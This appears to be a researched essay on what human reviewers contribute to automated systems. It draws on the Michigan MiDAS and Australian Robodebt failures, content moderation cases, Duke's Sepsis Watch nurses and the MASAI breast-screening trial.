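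The two systems still matter because they are the best audited examples of removing human review. Michigan later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings. An Australian royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, spent almost a year investigating Robodebt.

### From a mismatch to a fourfold penalty

People on unemployment benefits in Michigan had to report any work they did, and employers reported the wages they paid in each 13-week quarter. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, MiDAS compared the two. The agency asked employers to break wages down by week. If an employer didn't, MiDAS divided the quarter's total by 13 and treated the result as the person's earnings for every week, so anyone who had collected benefits during the quarter appeared to have cheated.

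Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) reports that Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in 2015 before he lost his job in early February. The agency claimed that he had earned $723.62, one-thirteenth of that total, every week until the end of March.

When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent the person a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information, then why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. The agency's rules treated the answer "I needed the money" as fraud, even if the person had just denied giving false information. Failing to reply within 10 days online or 14 days by mail also counted as fraud. Many people never saw the questionnaire, because MiDAS searched six years of records and sent it to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer checked.

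Fraud legally requires intent, which MiDAS could not judge. For an overpayment of $500 or more, people had to repay the money plus a penalty of four times that amount. Patti Jo Cahoo received a bill for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. People had 30 days to appeal, after which the state could seize their tax refunds and part of their wages.

Charette writes in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the agency wanted MiDAS to save money by eliminating more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff. Undark reports that the agency laid off hundreds of people who had investigated fraud. The number of people suspected of fraud soon rose to about five times the earlier average, just as the agency lost the staff who could have investigated them.

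CSG, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had recommended that MiDAS only suggest decisions and that an examiner review them. But CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalty seemed too harsh. Under its proposal, an examiner who disagreed with the computer would have needed a manager's approval. Because the penalty was fourfold, the staff's hesitation may have been a useful check, and CSG's plan would have made it harder for them to act on it.

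### Why 93% against 47.5% is not a clean comparison

In 2016 the agency rechecked 22,427 of the computer's fraud findings and decided that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were not fraud (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). Michigan congressman Sander Levin then demanded a review of all the other cases (Michigan Public, *State review*). The agency began with findings that had involved its staff in some way, and in May 2017 it announced that it had reversed 47.5% of the first 14,454 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

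The final results came in August, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Share of fraud findings reversed | Decided by computer | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Early results | 93% of 22,427 | 47.5% of 14,454 |
| Final results | 85% of 40,195 | 44% of 22,589 |

Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies the commonly quoted 93% figure to all of the agency's fraud findings, which is too high. The agency eventually reversed 43,928 of the 62,784 findings, or 70%, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). A reversal didn't always mean that the person owed nothing. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Calling these cases fraud was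 still a serious error, because an honest mistake over $1,000 could lead to a bill for $5,000.

The lower reversal rate in staff cases does not show that staff cut the error rate in half, because the agency did not assign cases to people or to the computer at random. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) describes the staff cases as ones that had included contact with the claimant. The computer decided many cases because the claimant had not replied. The agency's reviewers later overturned every finding based only on a failure to reply, whether or not the person had cheated. If most of the claimants who did not reply were in the computer's group, its reversal rate would have been much higher even if the staff had caught no errors.

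The boundary between the groups was also blurred. In court the agency estimated that only about 14.8% of the findings might have been fully automated, but its own review attributed 64% to the computer. Human review was nominal where staff did only clerical work. A case could count as involving staff merely because an employee clicked a box to record that no reply had arrived. In Hyon Pak's case, an employee typed his old answers into MiDAS, and about four hours later the computer issued a guilty finding and closed the case. Another employee testified that she saw no evidence of an automated decision.

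These figures also don't show what share of errors the staff caught, because they include only the accusations that went out, not those staff stopped. If 93 of every 100 suspicions that reached the staff were wrong, and they approved the seven correct ones and about six wrong ones, nearly half of their findings would be wrong even though they had caught 93% of the errors. But if only 47.5% of the suspicions were wrong, staff who approved everything would produce the same error rate without catching any errors. The actual share is probably somewhere between 0% and 93%.

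### What staff could and couldn't catch

In May 2017 the agency explained why it had overturned 6,872 fraud findings that involved staff. About 4,950 of them (72%) came from averaging wages over a quarter. Staff could use the same decision rules as the computer, so an employee who applied the averaging rule carefully still reached the wrong answer. Without the averaging cases, the reversal rate falls to about 20%.

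In another 15% of the reversals, or about 1,030 cases, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, it received relevant information after making its decision, and in 5% it found no overpayment.

Reviewers may catch the errors a faulty rule causes if they can call an employer to check the facts, but not if they have to follow the rule. Metro Times' *Criminalizing the unemployed* (2015) describes a hearing for a woman it calls Sue, who faced a bill of more than $11,000. She had started a job on Valentine's Day in 2014, but the state had spread her wages back to the beginning of January. Her employer's representative confirmed that the company had no record of her working before February 14, and the judge promptly dismissed the fraud claim. A reviewer who called the employer could have settled the matter before the state accused her.

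Carmelita Colvin's case took much longer. Her employer reported that she had quit, which would have made her ineligible for benefits, while Colvin believed she had lost her job. According to her lawyer, MiDAS automatically accepted the employer's account in such disputes. When the employer testified in late 2019, she admitted she had relied on second-hand accounts from two other workers. A judge cleared Colvin in early 2020, nearly six years after the accusation. By then, a sheriff's office had refused to hire her because of the accusation.

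Phone calls from the agency wouldn't have resolved every case, because some claimants had moved, some had committed fraud, and the agency says employers were often slow to provide weekly wages. But the accused couldn't easily call the agency either. The state auditor found that about 90% of more than 260,000 calls in one month of 2014 went unanswered.

Without effective review, the accused had to catch the errors themselves, and few did. Appeals resolved 4,955 cases, while the agency later reversed 43,928 findings that nobody had appealed. Even if every appeal succeeded, the accused caught only about 10% of the wrongful findings.

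### Robodebt and the burden of proof

Australia had used computers to find possible overpayments for years before Robodebt. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared with what their employers had told the tax office, then selected about 20,000 files a year with large discrepancies and strong signs of overpayment. An officer looked through each file and contacted the recipient. If the discrepancy was still unexplained, the officer required the employer to provide detailed pay records. This account comes from the royal commission's overview, which barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints at length.

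Under Robodebt, the department treated the employer's figure as correct unless the recipient disproved it. It sent recipients a letter telling them to go online and explain the discrepancy. If they didn't reply or couldn't supply acceptable details, the system averaged their income and demanded repayment. It did the same to some people who only confirmed that the yearly total was right, without warning them that confirming it could create a debt.

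Consider someone who earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses the job and earns nothing in the second half. Australian benefits depend on income in each fortnight, or two-week period, and there are 26 of these in a year. This person earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then correctly declared no income in the other 13 and received benefits. Averaging gives

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 per fortnight

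The person now appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits and reported none of it. Suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Although the person owes nothing, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, and could add a 10% penalty.

Averaging income works for somebody with a steady part-time job, but many people need benefits because their income is irregular. Averaging can also be a sensible way to choose which files to examine. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan saw nothing inherently wrong with using it to investigate an overpayment, but said that a fraud finding based on averaging alone was neither fair nor impartial. Robodebt treated a discrepancy as proof, whereas Australia's older system had mostly treated one as a reason to ask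 questions.

The department shifted the work of checking from its officers, who had legal powers to get pay records from employers, to people who had been on welfare, who could only ask for them. Some employers had closed, and some people were embarrassed to tell an old boss that they had been on welfare. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. It also left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

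The department could have predicted that many people would not respond. In its 2015 trials, only about 40% of recipients had made contact. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files its officers had once reviewed in a year. Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) add up to about 1.15 million reviews over the life of the scheme, which would have taken more than 57 years at the old pace. But the commission thought the old reviews had probably already found most of the overpaid money in the years they covered, because officers had started with the most suspicious files. The extra cases were therefore likely to include smaller debts and more innocent people.

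Australia has no figure comparable to Michigan's 93%. The government eventually canceled debts based wholly or partly on averaging because the method was unlawful, without establishing which recipients had been overpaid, though some did owe money. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The department also saved less on staff than planned because it had to bring in many temporary workers to handle enquiries.

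### The warnings that Australia ignored

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services pointed out that the law required officials to use a person's actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 a briefing told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. Within weeks, however, the proposal going to Cabinet said that no legislation was needed. It didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that how income was assessed would not change.

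By early 2017 the press was running many stories about demonstrably wrong debts, and one report described a young man's suicide. The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme then. Instead, ministers defended it and attacked its critics. Roughly four in five of the 1.15 million reviews took place after that.

One outside check came from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies and examined the scheme in 2017. Officials defended averaging with a weak legal opinion and an untrue explanation of their earlier advice. The Ombudsman chose not to question the scheme's legality and reported that it calculated debts accurately from the available information. For years, ministers cited this report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

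Several members of a tribunal threw out individual debts because an average can't prove what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. The department followed these rulings in the cases concerned and didn't appeal them, but it kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore.

In 2018 an outside law firm also advised, in a draft, that averaging was not permissible. Officials never had the draft finalized and did not act on it. The government kept raising debts based solely on averages until November 2019, stopping after its most senior legal adviser had reached the same conclusion and while it was settling a court challenge.

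### What the two governments put back

In August 2015, Michigan stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases. Two months later, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Requirements to Protect Individual Rights* (2015) required agency staff in every state to make fraud decisions, because these involve judging credibility and intent. States also had to contact the person accused and verify the computer's information. Later guidance from the department required them to try to check weekly earnings with the employer.

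A Michigan law, summarized in *2015 House Bill 4982 / 2016 Public Act 522*, forbids penalties based on a "computer identified discrepancy" unless a person has examined the evidence for intent. It passed 108 to 0 in the House and 37 to 0 in the Senate. Kohl says the state also cut its 400% penalty to 100%.

Bringing back people was not enough by itself. After staff had taken over the decisions, David Blanchard, a lawyer for the accused, told Metro Times that individuals were still applying many of the system's "abusive standards." A 2017 settlement changed some of the rules too. The agency agreed to make all reasonable attempts to contact claimants, obtain wage records that it could match to particular weeks, and wait for appeals to finish before collecting money, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined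 fraud cases* (2017). The weekly records removed the need for averaging, which had caused most of the reversals in cases involving staff.

The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding $20.8 million. In January 2024, a court approved a settlement under which about 3,000 people shared a further $20 million for the damage the accusations had done (Carr, in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

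On November 9, 2026, Michigan's unemployment agency replaced its computer system with one called MiUI. *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that the agency wants to automate standard procedures so that its staff can spend more time on complex claims. The routine tasks it lists include filing claims and recording job searches, but not deciding who committed fraud.

Australia's government accepted all 56 of the royal commission's recommendations in 2023, some of them only in principle. It promised a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and said it would bring back the Administrative Review Council, a body that advises on how agencies make decisions. It also agreed to consult front-line staff when it designs new programs and to let welfare recipients deal with the agency online, in person or by phone.

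## What were the reviewers doing besides spotting mistakes?

A call from a Michigan caseworker to an employer would have supplied a missing fact and delayed the accusation until the employer answered. Reviewers elsewhere also did more than find errors. MSN's editors kept whole publishers off the front page, and Facebook's moderators made decisions that the company later used to train its software.

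The cases suggest that reviewers performed nine functions. Accuracy comparisons such as Meta's "13 percent fewer mistakes than humans" measure the first (detecting errors) and part of the second (judging context), but not the other seven.

### What a reviewer does with a single item

*Detecting errors* means finding what is wrong in an output, using the knowledge and sources at hand. Researchers have measured this function better than the others, as in the study of medical dictation. YouTube lost much of this function in 2020, when its software took down many harmless videos.

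*Judging context and taste* means deciding whether something is acceptable in a particular setting, even if nothing in it is false. MSN's poll on how Lilie James died made no false claim, but it was cruel. In workshops for *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), 33 people who work in or study moderation agreed that it has to take context into account. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that AI "can only look backward", so people must deal with new meanings. That is too strong, because a company can tell a language model about a new slur the day the company learns of it, though spotting the slur is harder.

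Reviewers also vetted sources, deciding whom to trust before reading what they had written. MSN lost much of this vetting when its software began featuring stories from BNN and Race Track. The evidence comes from editors' accounts of their own work, not from researchers observing them.

*Obtaining information that the system lacks* means looking or asking beyond the file. Australia's officers did this when they required employers to provide pay records, a job that Robodebt passed to welfare recipients. Moderators do it too. For *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*, Roberts, Wood and Eadon interviewed 19 members of the moderation team at a chat platform they call FanBase. When a user reported a message, a moderator opened a special mode that showed the message's context and technical details, checked whether the report was accurate, and ran any suspicious link through a virus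 checker. Software can do some of this if engineers give it the same access.

### What reviewers do across many items

*Noticing patterns and warning others* means recognizing that several odd cases share a cause and telling someone who can act on it. FanBase had squads for extremism, child sexual abuse, self-harm and other subjects, so the same people saw many similar cases. In Australia, tribunal members recognized the flaw in averaging, but their rulings on individual debts did not change the system.

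Reviewers also produce the corrections that train the system, as a by-product of ordinary review. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which people label posts according to the rules and a model learns from the labels. Facebook's AI had fewer of these human decisions to learn from in 2020. This function may be shrinking, because a large language model can apply a written policy without labeled examples. But Meta still trained its new models partly on reviewers' appeal decisions, and a company needs some trusted judgments to check whether a model applies the policy correctly.

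*Limiting speed* keeps down the number of errors a system can make before anyone notices. If a system handles *v* items a week, errs on a share *e* of them and runs for *t* weeks before somebody stops it, the number of errors is

*v* × *e* × *t*

If an agency's rule is wrong in 30% of cases and the agency takes ten weeks to stop using it, it makes about 1,150 errors at the old Australian pace of 20,000 files a year, and 60,000 at Robodebt's pace of 20,000 letters a week. The gap would be smaller if a flood of complaints made the agency stop sooner, but years of complaints didn't do that with Robodebt.

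Slow review limits wrong decisions, which protects innocent people in a fraud investigation, but it also delays right ones. Someone who posts about suicidal thoughts may die before anyone responds.

*Holding the authority to stop* means being able to prevent or reverse an output and being free to do so. MSN's editors lost this authority in 2020, when managers warned them that the software might republish a story they had deleted. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls nominal review "fictional human oversight" and argues that reviewers also need protection within the organization.

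Protection from production pressure is easy to overlook. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, quote a supervisor at a car company whose team leaders could stop the line but had production targets to meet. When 20% of the output was "garbage", they wouldn't stop to fix the problem because they would miss the target.

A reviewer can also explain a decision, hear an objection and take responsibility. People accused of fraud in Michigan often couldn't reach anyone at the agency by phone. But a reviewer needs some control over the result. Someone who signs off on thousands of decisions without time to read them can take the blame for an error but can't do much to prevent it.

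| Function | Case where its loss shows | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting errors | YouTube, 2020: software removed many harmless videos | Strong: appeal figures, plus measured catch rates in other fields |
| Judging context and taste | Instagram, 2020: action on self-harm posts fell 79%. MSN: the poll on a woman's death | Fairly strong for context, weak for taste |
| Vetting sources | MSN, 2023: false stories from unreliable publishers | Moderate: a report from before the failures describes this work, but nobody counted the errors |
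| Obtaining missing information | Michigan and Robodebt: agencies relied on averages without getting detailed pay records | Strong: official reviews and a public inquiry |
| Noticing patterns and warning others | Robodebt: rulings on single debts did not stop the averaging | Weak: people gave warnings, but officials ignored them |
| Producing corrections | Facebook, 2020: fewer decisions for its AI to learn from | Moderate: a manager acknowledged it, without figures |
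| Limiting speed | Robodebt: as many letters in a week as reviews in a year before | Strong for the volume, weaker for how many errors a slower system would have avoided |
| Holding the authority to stop | MSN, 2020: software could override an editor's deletion | Moderate: clear examples, but few of them |
| Being answerable | Michigan: most calls went unanswered | Strong that people could not get through, weak on how many errors a conversation would have corrected |

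Much of the evidence on reviewers' other work is thin because researchers have concentrated on how well they spot mistakes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who supervise AI agents, finds that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled experiments with mostly artificial checking tasks. An experiment that measures how many errors people find in finished outputs can't show whether they would have phoned an employer or warned a colleague.

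### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

One of the most detailed field studies of this work comes from Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, which added people to an AI system. In November 2018, the hospital introduced Sepsis Watch, a model that estimated every hour how likely each emergency patient was to develop sepsis within the next four hours. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can shut down a patient's organs. Doctors can treat it if they catch it early, but its symptoms resemble those of many other conditions.

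The emergency doctors had no time to watch another screen, so the hospital gave the job to its rapid response nurses, who worked in another part of the building. The app showed each patient as a colored card. When a card was red (high risk) or black (already meeting the criteria for sepsis), a nurse read the patient's chart and called the doctor in charge. If the doctor agreed that sepsis was likely, the nurse monitored the treatment until it was complete.

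The procedure for using the hospital's new system left out much of what made the system work. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins) describes how the system upset relationships at the hospital and how nurses did most of the "repair work" needed to make it usable. Nurses now had to call senior doctors they had often never met and raise a possible diagnosis, which reversed the usual chain of command. One nurse remembered thinking, "Are you kidding me?", according to *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (Hao, 2023).

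Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors in early 2019. The nurses had worked out their own methods, such as discussing several patients from the same area in one call and avoiding calls just before a shift change. Some began by asking whether it was a good time, and others mentioned a detail from the chart to show that they had looked at the case. Hao writes that they settled on one call a day, but that seems hard to reconcile with a model that predicts only four hours ahead.

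The nurses screened the model's output before they called doctors, so part of their work was detecting errors. They also added information from the chart and gave the doctors a person to talk to. Doctors said they often ignored automatic alerts in the hospital's record system, but a call got their attention immediately. But the nurses had little authority. One said she didn't argue with doctors who weren't worried about sepsis, because they could see the patient and she was looking at a screen.

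The doctors were less impressed than the nurses. One said that whenever he ordered blood cultures, a test for infection, he would get a Sepsis Watch call an hour later about something he had already considered. Another had at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call. The nurses also caused delays by waiting for more information to appear in the chart, which used up some of the time gained from the model's early warning. After the interviews, Duke stopped requiring calls about patients whom a doctor had already started treating or had clearly ruled out.

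The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which built the system, reports that the hospital doubled its compliance with a standard set of early sepsis treatments after the launch. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the model's effect from the nurses'. Elish and Watkins wondered whether care improved because the calls kept sepsis on doctors' minds, according to Royer's (2020) summary of *Repairing Innovation*. One doctor told Sandhu's team about imagining the Sepsis Watch staff upstairs looking down and waiting for them to call.

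If most of the benefit came from the reminders, a hospital that sent the same scores straight to doctors' screens would lose much of it, even with a better model. Duke could have tested this by having the nurses make similar calls based on the warning score they had used before. The interviews can't settle the question because they covered 15 volunteers at one hospital, and four of them had helped develop the program.

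### The job description and the job

The procedure at Duke required nurses to call a doctor but didn't cover how to get a busy stranger to listen. Every job has some gap between the written procedure and what people actually do. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) summarizes research by Fox and colleagues at two waste facilities, where workers kept adjusting, troubleshooting and repairing AI systems to make up for what the systems couldn't do. Fox and colleagues call this "patchwork".

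At FanBase, the written target was 500 reports a week, or about five minutes each in a 40-hour week. The team also did work that the target didn't count. Moderators asked one another for second opinions in a shared chat room, and they needed a colleague to agree before they deleted a very large chat room. After the 2020 American election, the team spent an hour or two debating what to do about false claims of fraud. They reached no firm conclusion and, as one moderator recalled, just warned some users. On a chart of reports handled, those hours would look like a drop in output. But the debate, which included the people who had read the posts, was also an early attempt to write a misinformation policy for the company.

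FanBase treated its moderators unusually well, and more than half of those interviewed had worked there for seven months or less. This case can show what moderators do when they have time and respect, but not what they typically do.

Managers have to judge work by something they can see. Star and Strauss (1999) argue in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* that no work is visible or invisible in itself, because people see it only through indicators such as a finished object. The podcast Talking About Organizations explains in its summary of the article that sometimes the product is visible but the worker isn't, and sometimes the reverse. MSN's readers saw the front page but not the editors. A caseworker's manager could see the caseworker at a desk but not the accusation the caseworker had decided not to make. Outsourced moderators and their work may both be hidden. The moderators are often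 in another country, and Blackwell writes that companies impose strict non-disclosure agreements on people who work in moderation.

If a company judges its moderators by how many reports they handle, they will seem to do the same job as software, only more slowly. This measure can also change how they work. Tania Chatterjee interviewed outsourced moderators in India and found that they often gave priority to items they could assess quickly, which could leave harmful posts up and take harmless ones down, according to the University of Queensland (2025). Strict performance targets and insecure jobs influence moderators' decisions, according to an article in The Conversation (2025). A company with these working conditions may have lost most of the nine functions before it dismisses anyone. Replacing the moderators with software would then look harmless, and might even be an improvement.

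### Did anyone intend these functions?

In *Manifest and Latent Functions*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1957) defines a practice's *manifest functions* as the benefits people intend and recognize, and its *latent functions* as those they neither intend nor recognize. His best-known example is the rain ceremony of the Hopi, a Native American people. The ceremony doesn't produce rain, but it may strengthen the group by bringing its scattered members together. Someone who judged it only by rainfall would miss this benefit and see no reason to keep the ceremony.

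Limiting speed fits the definition well. Compliance officers slowed down Australia's debt collection because each officer could get through only so many files, though Australia didn't hire them for that purpose. The vigilance that Duke's doctors felt while waiting for the phone to ring may be another example.

The people doing the work, or those close to it, knew about most of the nine functions, so these were not latent in Merton's strict sense. PA Media's team had detailed rules about pictures, and Facebook's engineers had built systems that learned from moderators' decisions. It is often unclear whether the executives who approved the cuts knew about these functions, but they could have found out by asking.

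Some organizations understood the consequences when they cut reviewers. Australia's officials deliberately made welfare recipients responsible for getting pay records, and YouTube openly accepted more wrongful removals. Merton's distinction helps explain cuts that managers made without understanding the reviewers' job, but it doesn't excuse cuts whose harms they understood and expected someone else to bear.

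### Why prevented errors go uncounted

Even a manager who asks the right questions may not be able to find out how many errors the reviewers catch. Suppose a website publishes 10,000 items and readers find errors in 100 of them. The software may have made 100 errors and the reviewers caught none, or it may have made 500 and the reviewers caught 400. The published items look equally good in both cases, but removing the reviewers would raise the number of errors to 500 in the second case and leave it unchanged in the first.

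To tell these situations apart, an organization has to keep a record of what the reviewers changed. The dictation researchers could calculate catch rates because they had a copy of each note at every stage, and YouTube knows how many flagged videos its reviewers clear because it counts those decisions. But when an MSN editor skipped a dubious story and featured a better one, there was no correction to count. Good vetting can even lower the count, because an editor who keeps an unreliable publisher off the site prevents errors that a colleague might later have caught and recorded.

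The drawbacks of review are easier to see than its benefits. Salaries appear in the budget, delays annoy customers, and reviewers' own mistakes produce complaints. A manager who counts only what the organization records will find reviewers expensive and fallible, and will see less evidence of their value the better they are at preventing errors.

Repenning and Sterman found the same problem in industry when they studied more than a dozen attempts to improve how companies work, in fields from chemicals to cars. The title of their article comes from an engineer at a car company who complained that his employer rewarded people for rescuing troubled projects but not for preventing the trouble.

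They also explain why neglect can look like success at first. If a factory skips maintenance, output rises immediately because the machines keep running, and the breakdowns come later. Cutting reviewers can follow the same pattern. Microsoft saved on wages in 2020, but the best-known false stories didn't appear on MSN until 2023, after other changes to the site.

Managers can learn the wrong lesson from the delay. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, a company needs six more hours of productive work per employee each week and pressures its staff. The employees find two of those hours by taking fewer breaks and four by cutting back on training and improvement. Their managers see only the extra output and conclude that people had been slacking for six hours a week, when the true figure was two. A moderation team that loses half its staff could similarly keep up by dropping second opinions.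 Its managers might then decide that the team had been too big and cut it again.

Repenning and Sterman studied production and product development, so applying their argument to reviewers is an inference. The comparison is also imperfect because a neglected machine only gets worse, while moderation software may be improving as the company cuts its reviewers. Whether quality falls depends on whether the improvement outpaces the cuts, and a company that doesn't count prevented errors can't tell.

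### Reasons to doubt the list

Former reviewers have every reason to describe their old jobs as indispensable, and a scandal gives them a chance to do so, so descriptions from before the failure are a useful check. For vetting sources, there is the *Guardian*'s May 2020 report on MSN's team. Obtaining information was part of Australia's normal procedure long before Robodebt. The earlier evidence for judging taste is only partial, since the British team had rules about pictures but apparently none about polls. The claim that Meta's staff quietly rescued users from bad decisions rests on what employees said after the layoffs.

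A reviewer can also perform a function without adding much value. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) recalls an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which the committees that chose papers did better than chance, "but not by a very large margin". It then asks whether a paper will still need several reviewers if software handles verification and one expert judges its importance. In Michigan, an employee who clicked a box to record that no reply had arrived performed almost none of the nine functions.

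Merton warned against assuming that every established practice is useful. Elwell, in *Merton on Structural Functionalism*, explains that Merton also wrote about *dysfunctions*, or harmful consequences, and thought that a practice could help some groups but not others. FanBase's debate about election misinformation is an example of mixed effects, because the moderators who supplied the context also brought their politics and their fear of appearing political. One moderator worried that the mostly left-leaning team was being too lenient with right-wing chat rooms to avoid seeming biased.

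Merton also held that different arrangements can serve the same function, so an organization that removes a reviewer doesn't necessarily lose what the reviewer did. With weekly wage records, Michigan no longer needed a caseworker to question an average.

Other changes can make lost reviewers look more important than they were. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company lost half its workforce, including nearly a third of its trust and safety team. The share of hate speech on the site quadrupled within weeks, according to research that Blackwell cites. But Musk also reinstated more than 6,000 banned accounts. Hate speech might have risen even if every moderator had stayed, so the increase is poor evidence of what the moderators had been preventing.

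The choice of cases is a bigger problem. MSN, Robodebt and MiDAS are famous because they went wrong. Suppose 1,000 organizations dismiss the people who vet their sources, and 20 of them end up in the news for publishing something false. Anyone who studies only those 20 may conclude that losing the vetting leads to disaster, because they leave out the 980 that lost it too and stayed out of the news. Some of the 980 may have published errors that nobody noticed, while others may have had a single, reliable supplier, so there was nothing for the vetting to catch.

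## When has removing a human reviewer done no harm?

The best evidence that an organization can safely remove a reviewer comes from breast screening. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software picked out the mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) that needed only one human reader instead of two. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The researchers chose this case before they knew how it would turn out, so the result is free of the bias that comes from studying only famous failures. But a human still read every mammogram, with help from the new software.

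### Why two radiologists read each mammogram

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. If they suspect cancer, the clinic calls the woman back for more tests. Two radiologists discuss the difficult cases in a consensus meeting. In the region where the MASAI trial took place, the second radiologist can see the first one's verdict, which may make the two more likely to make the same mistake.

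A second radiologist reading each mammogram finds few additional cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one more per 2,300 women. At the paper's assumed rate of 50 mammograms an hour, finding that one cancer takes the second radiologist about 45 hours. Finding it may save a life, but many countries are short of breast radiologists, who could spend those hours on patients already waiting for a diagnosis.

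### Who kept a second reader

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI team randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to either standard double reading or reading supported by a program called Transpara. Transpara scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. This was selective routing, except that a person still read the low-risk mammograms.

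The software also helped the radiologists who remained. They could see the risk score, and when the score was 8 or more, they could switch on marks highlighting suspicious spots after first looking without them.

After about 80,000 women had joined the trial, Lång and colleagues checked how well the scores separated those with cancer from those without. In the AI group, the 7% of women who scored 10 had 208 of the 244 cancers that screening found. The 30,464 women who scored 1 to 7 had six. These counts leave out cancers that the single reader missed, so we can't tell from them exactly how many more a second reader would have found. But even if a second reader had doubled the number found among women who scored 1 to 7, finding those six extra cancers would have taken more than 30,000 extra readings.

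### What happened to the women

The first four rows of the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The last two come from the trial's final results, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

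| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They were the trial's main outcome because a program can find more cancers overall while missing more of the fast-growing ones. The last row shows the share of cancers the whole process caught, which rose even though most women's scans no longer had a second reader.

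The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in the AI group. They found 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. So the trial narrowly met its target, but it didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. An 18% increase would have meant about 17 more interval cancers among these women.

Screening in the AI group found 76 more cancers, but the rates in the table imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably have stayed hidden until the next screening, or might never have caused trouble, in which case treating them would be a harm. However, 53 of the 76 were invasive, and the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade, least dangerous type of early cancer than the other group. Later screening rounds should show how much the women gained.

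MASAI also took away the second reader for 92% of the AI group while giving the first reader new software. If single reading alone missed 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than double reading, as in the meta-analysis, it would have missed about 22 more cancers among these women, and the software more than made up for them. The true loss was probably smaller, because these women were at lower risk. A third group with two readers and the software could have shown how much the second reader still added. Without that group, the trial shows only that one radiologist with this software did at least as well as two without it. A hospital that drops its second readers without adding the software can't expect the same result.

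### What the design got right

The remaining radiologist had real authority to overrule the software. Radiologists were told to recall women whose scores were in roughly the top 1%, except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 39% of them. If they had followed the software every time, they would have recalled about 400 more women than the 1,110 they did.

The team also decided in advance that it could stop the trial if screening in the AI group found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. It watched the overall recall rate throughout, because a fall could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers. The team needed these early warnings because interval cancers take years to appear, so a review after a month would have shown the time saved but hardly any of the missed cancers.

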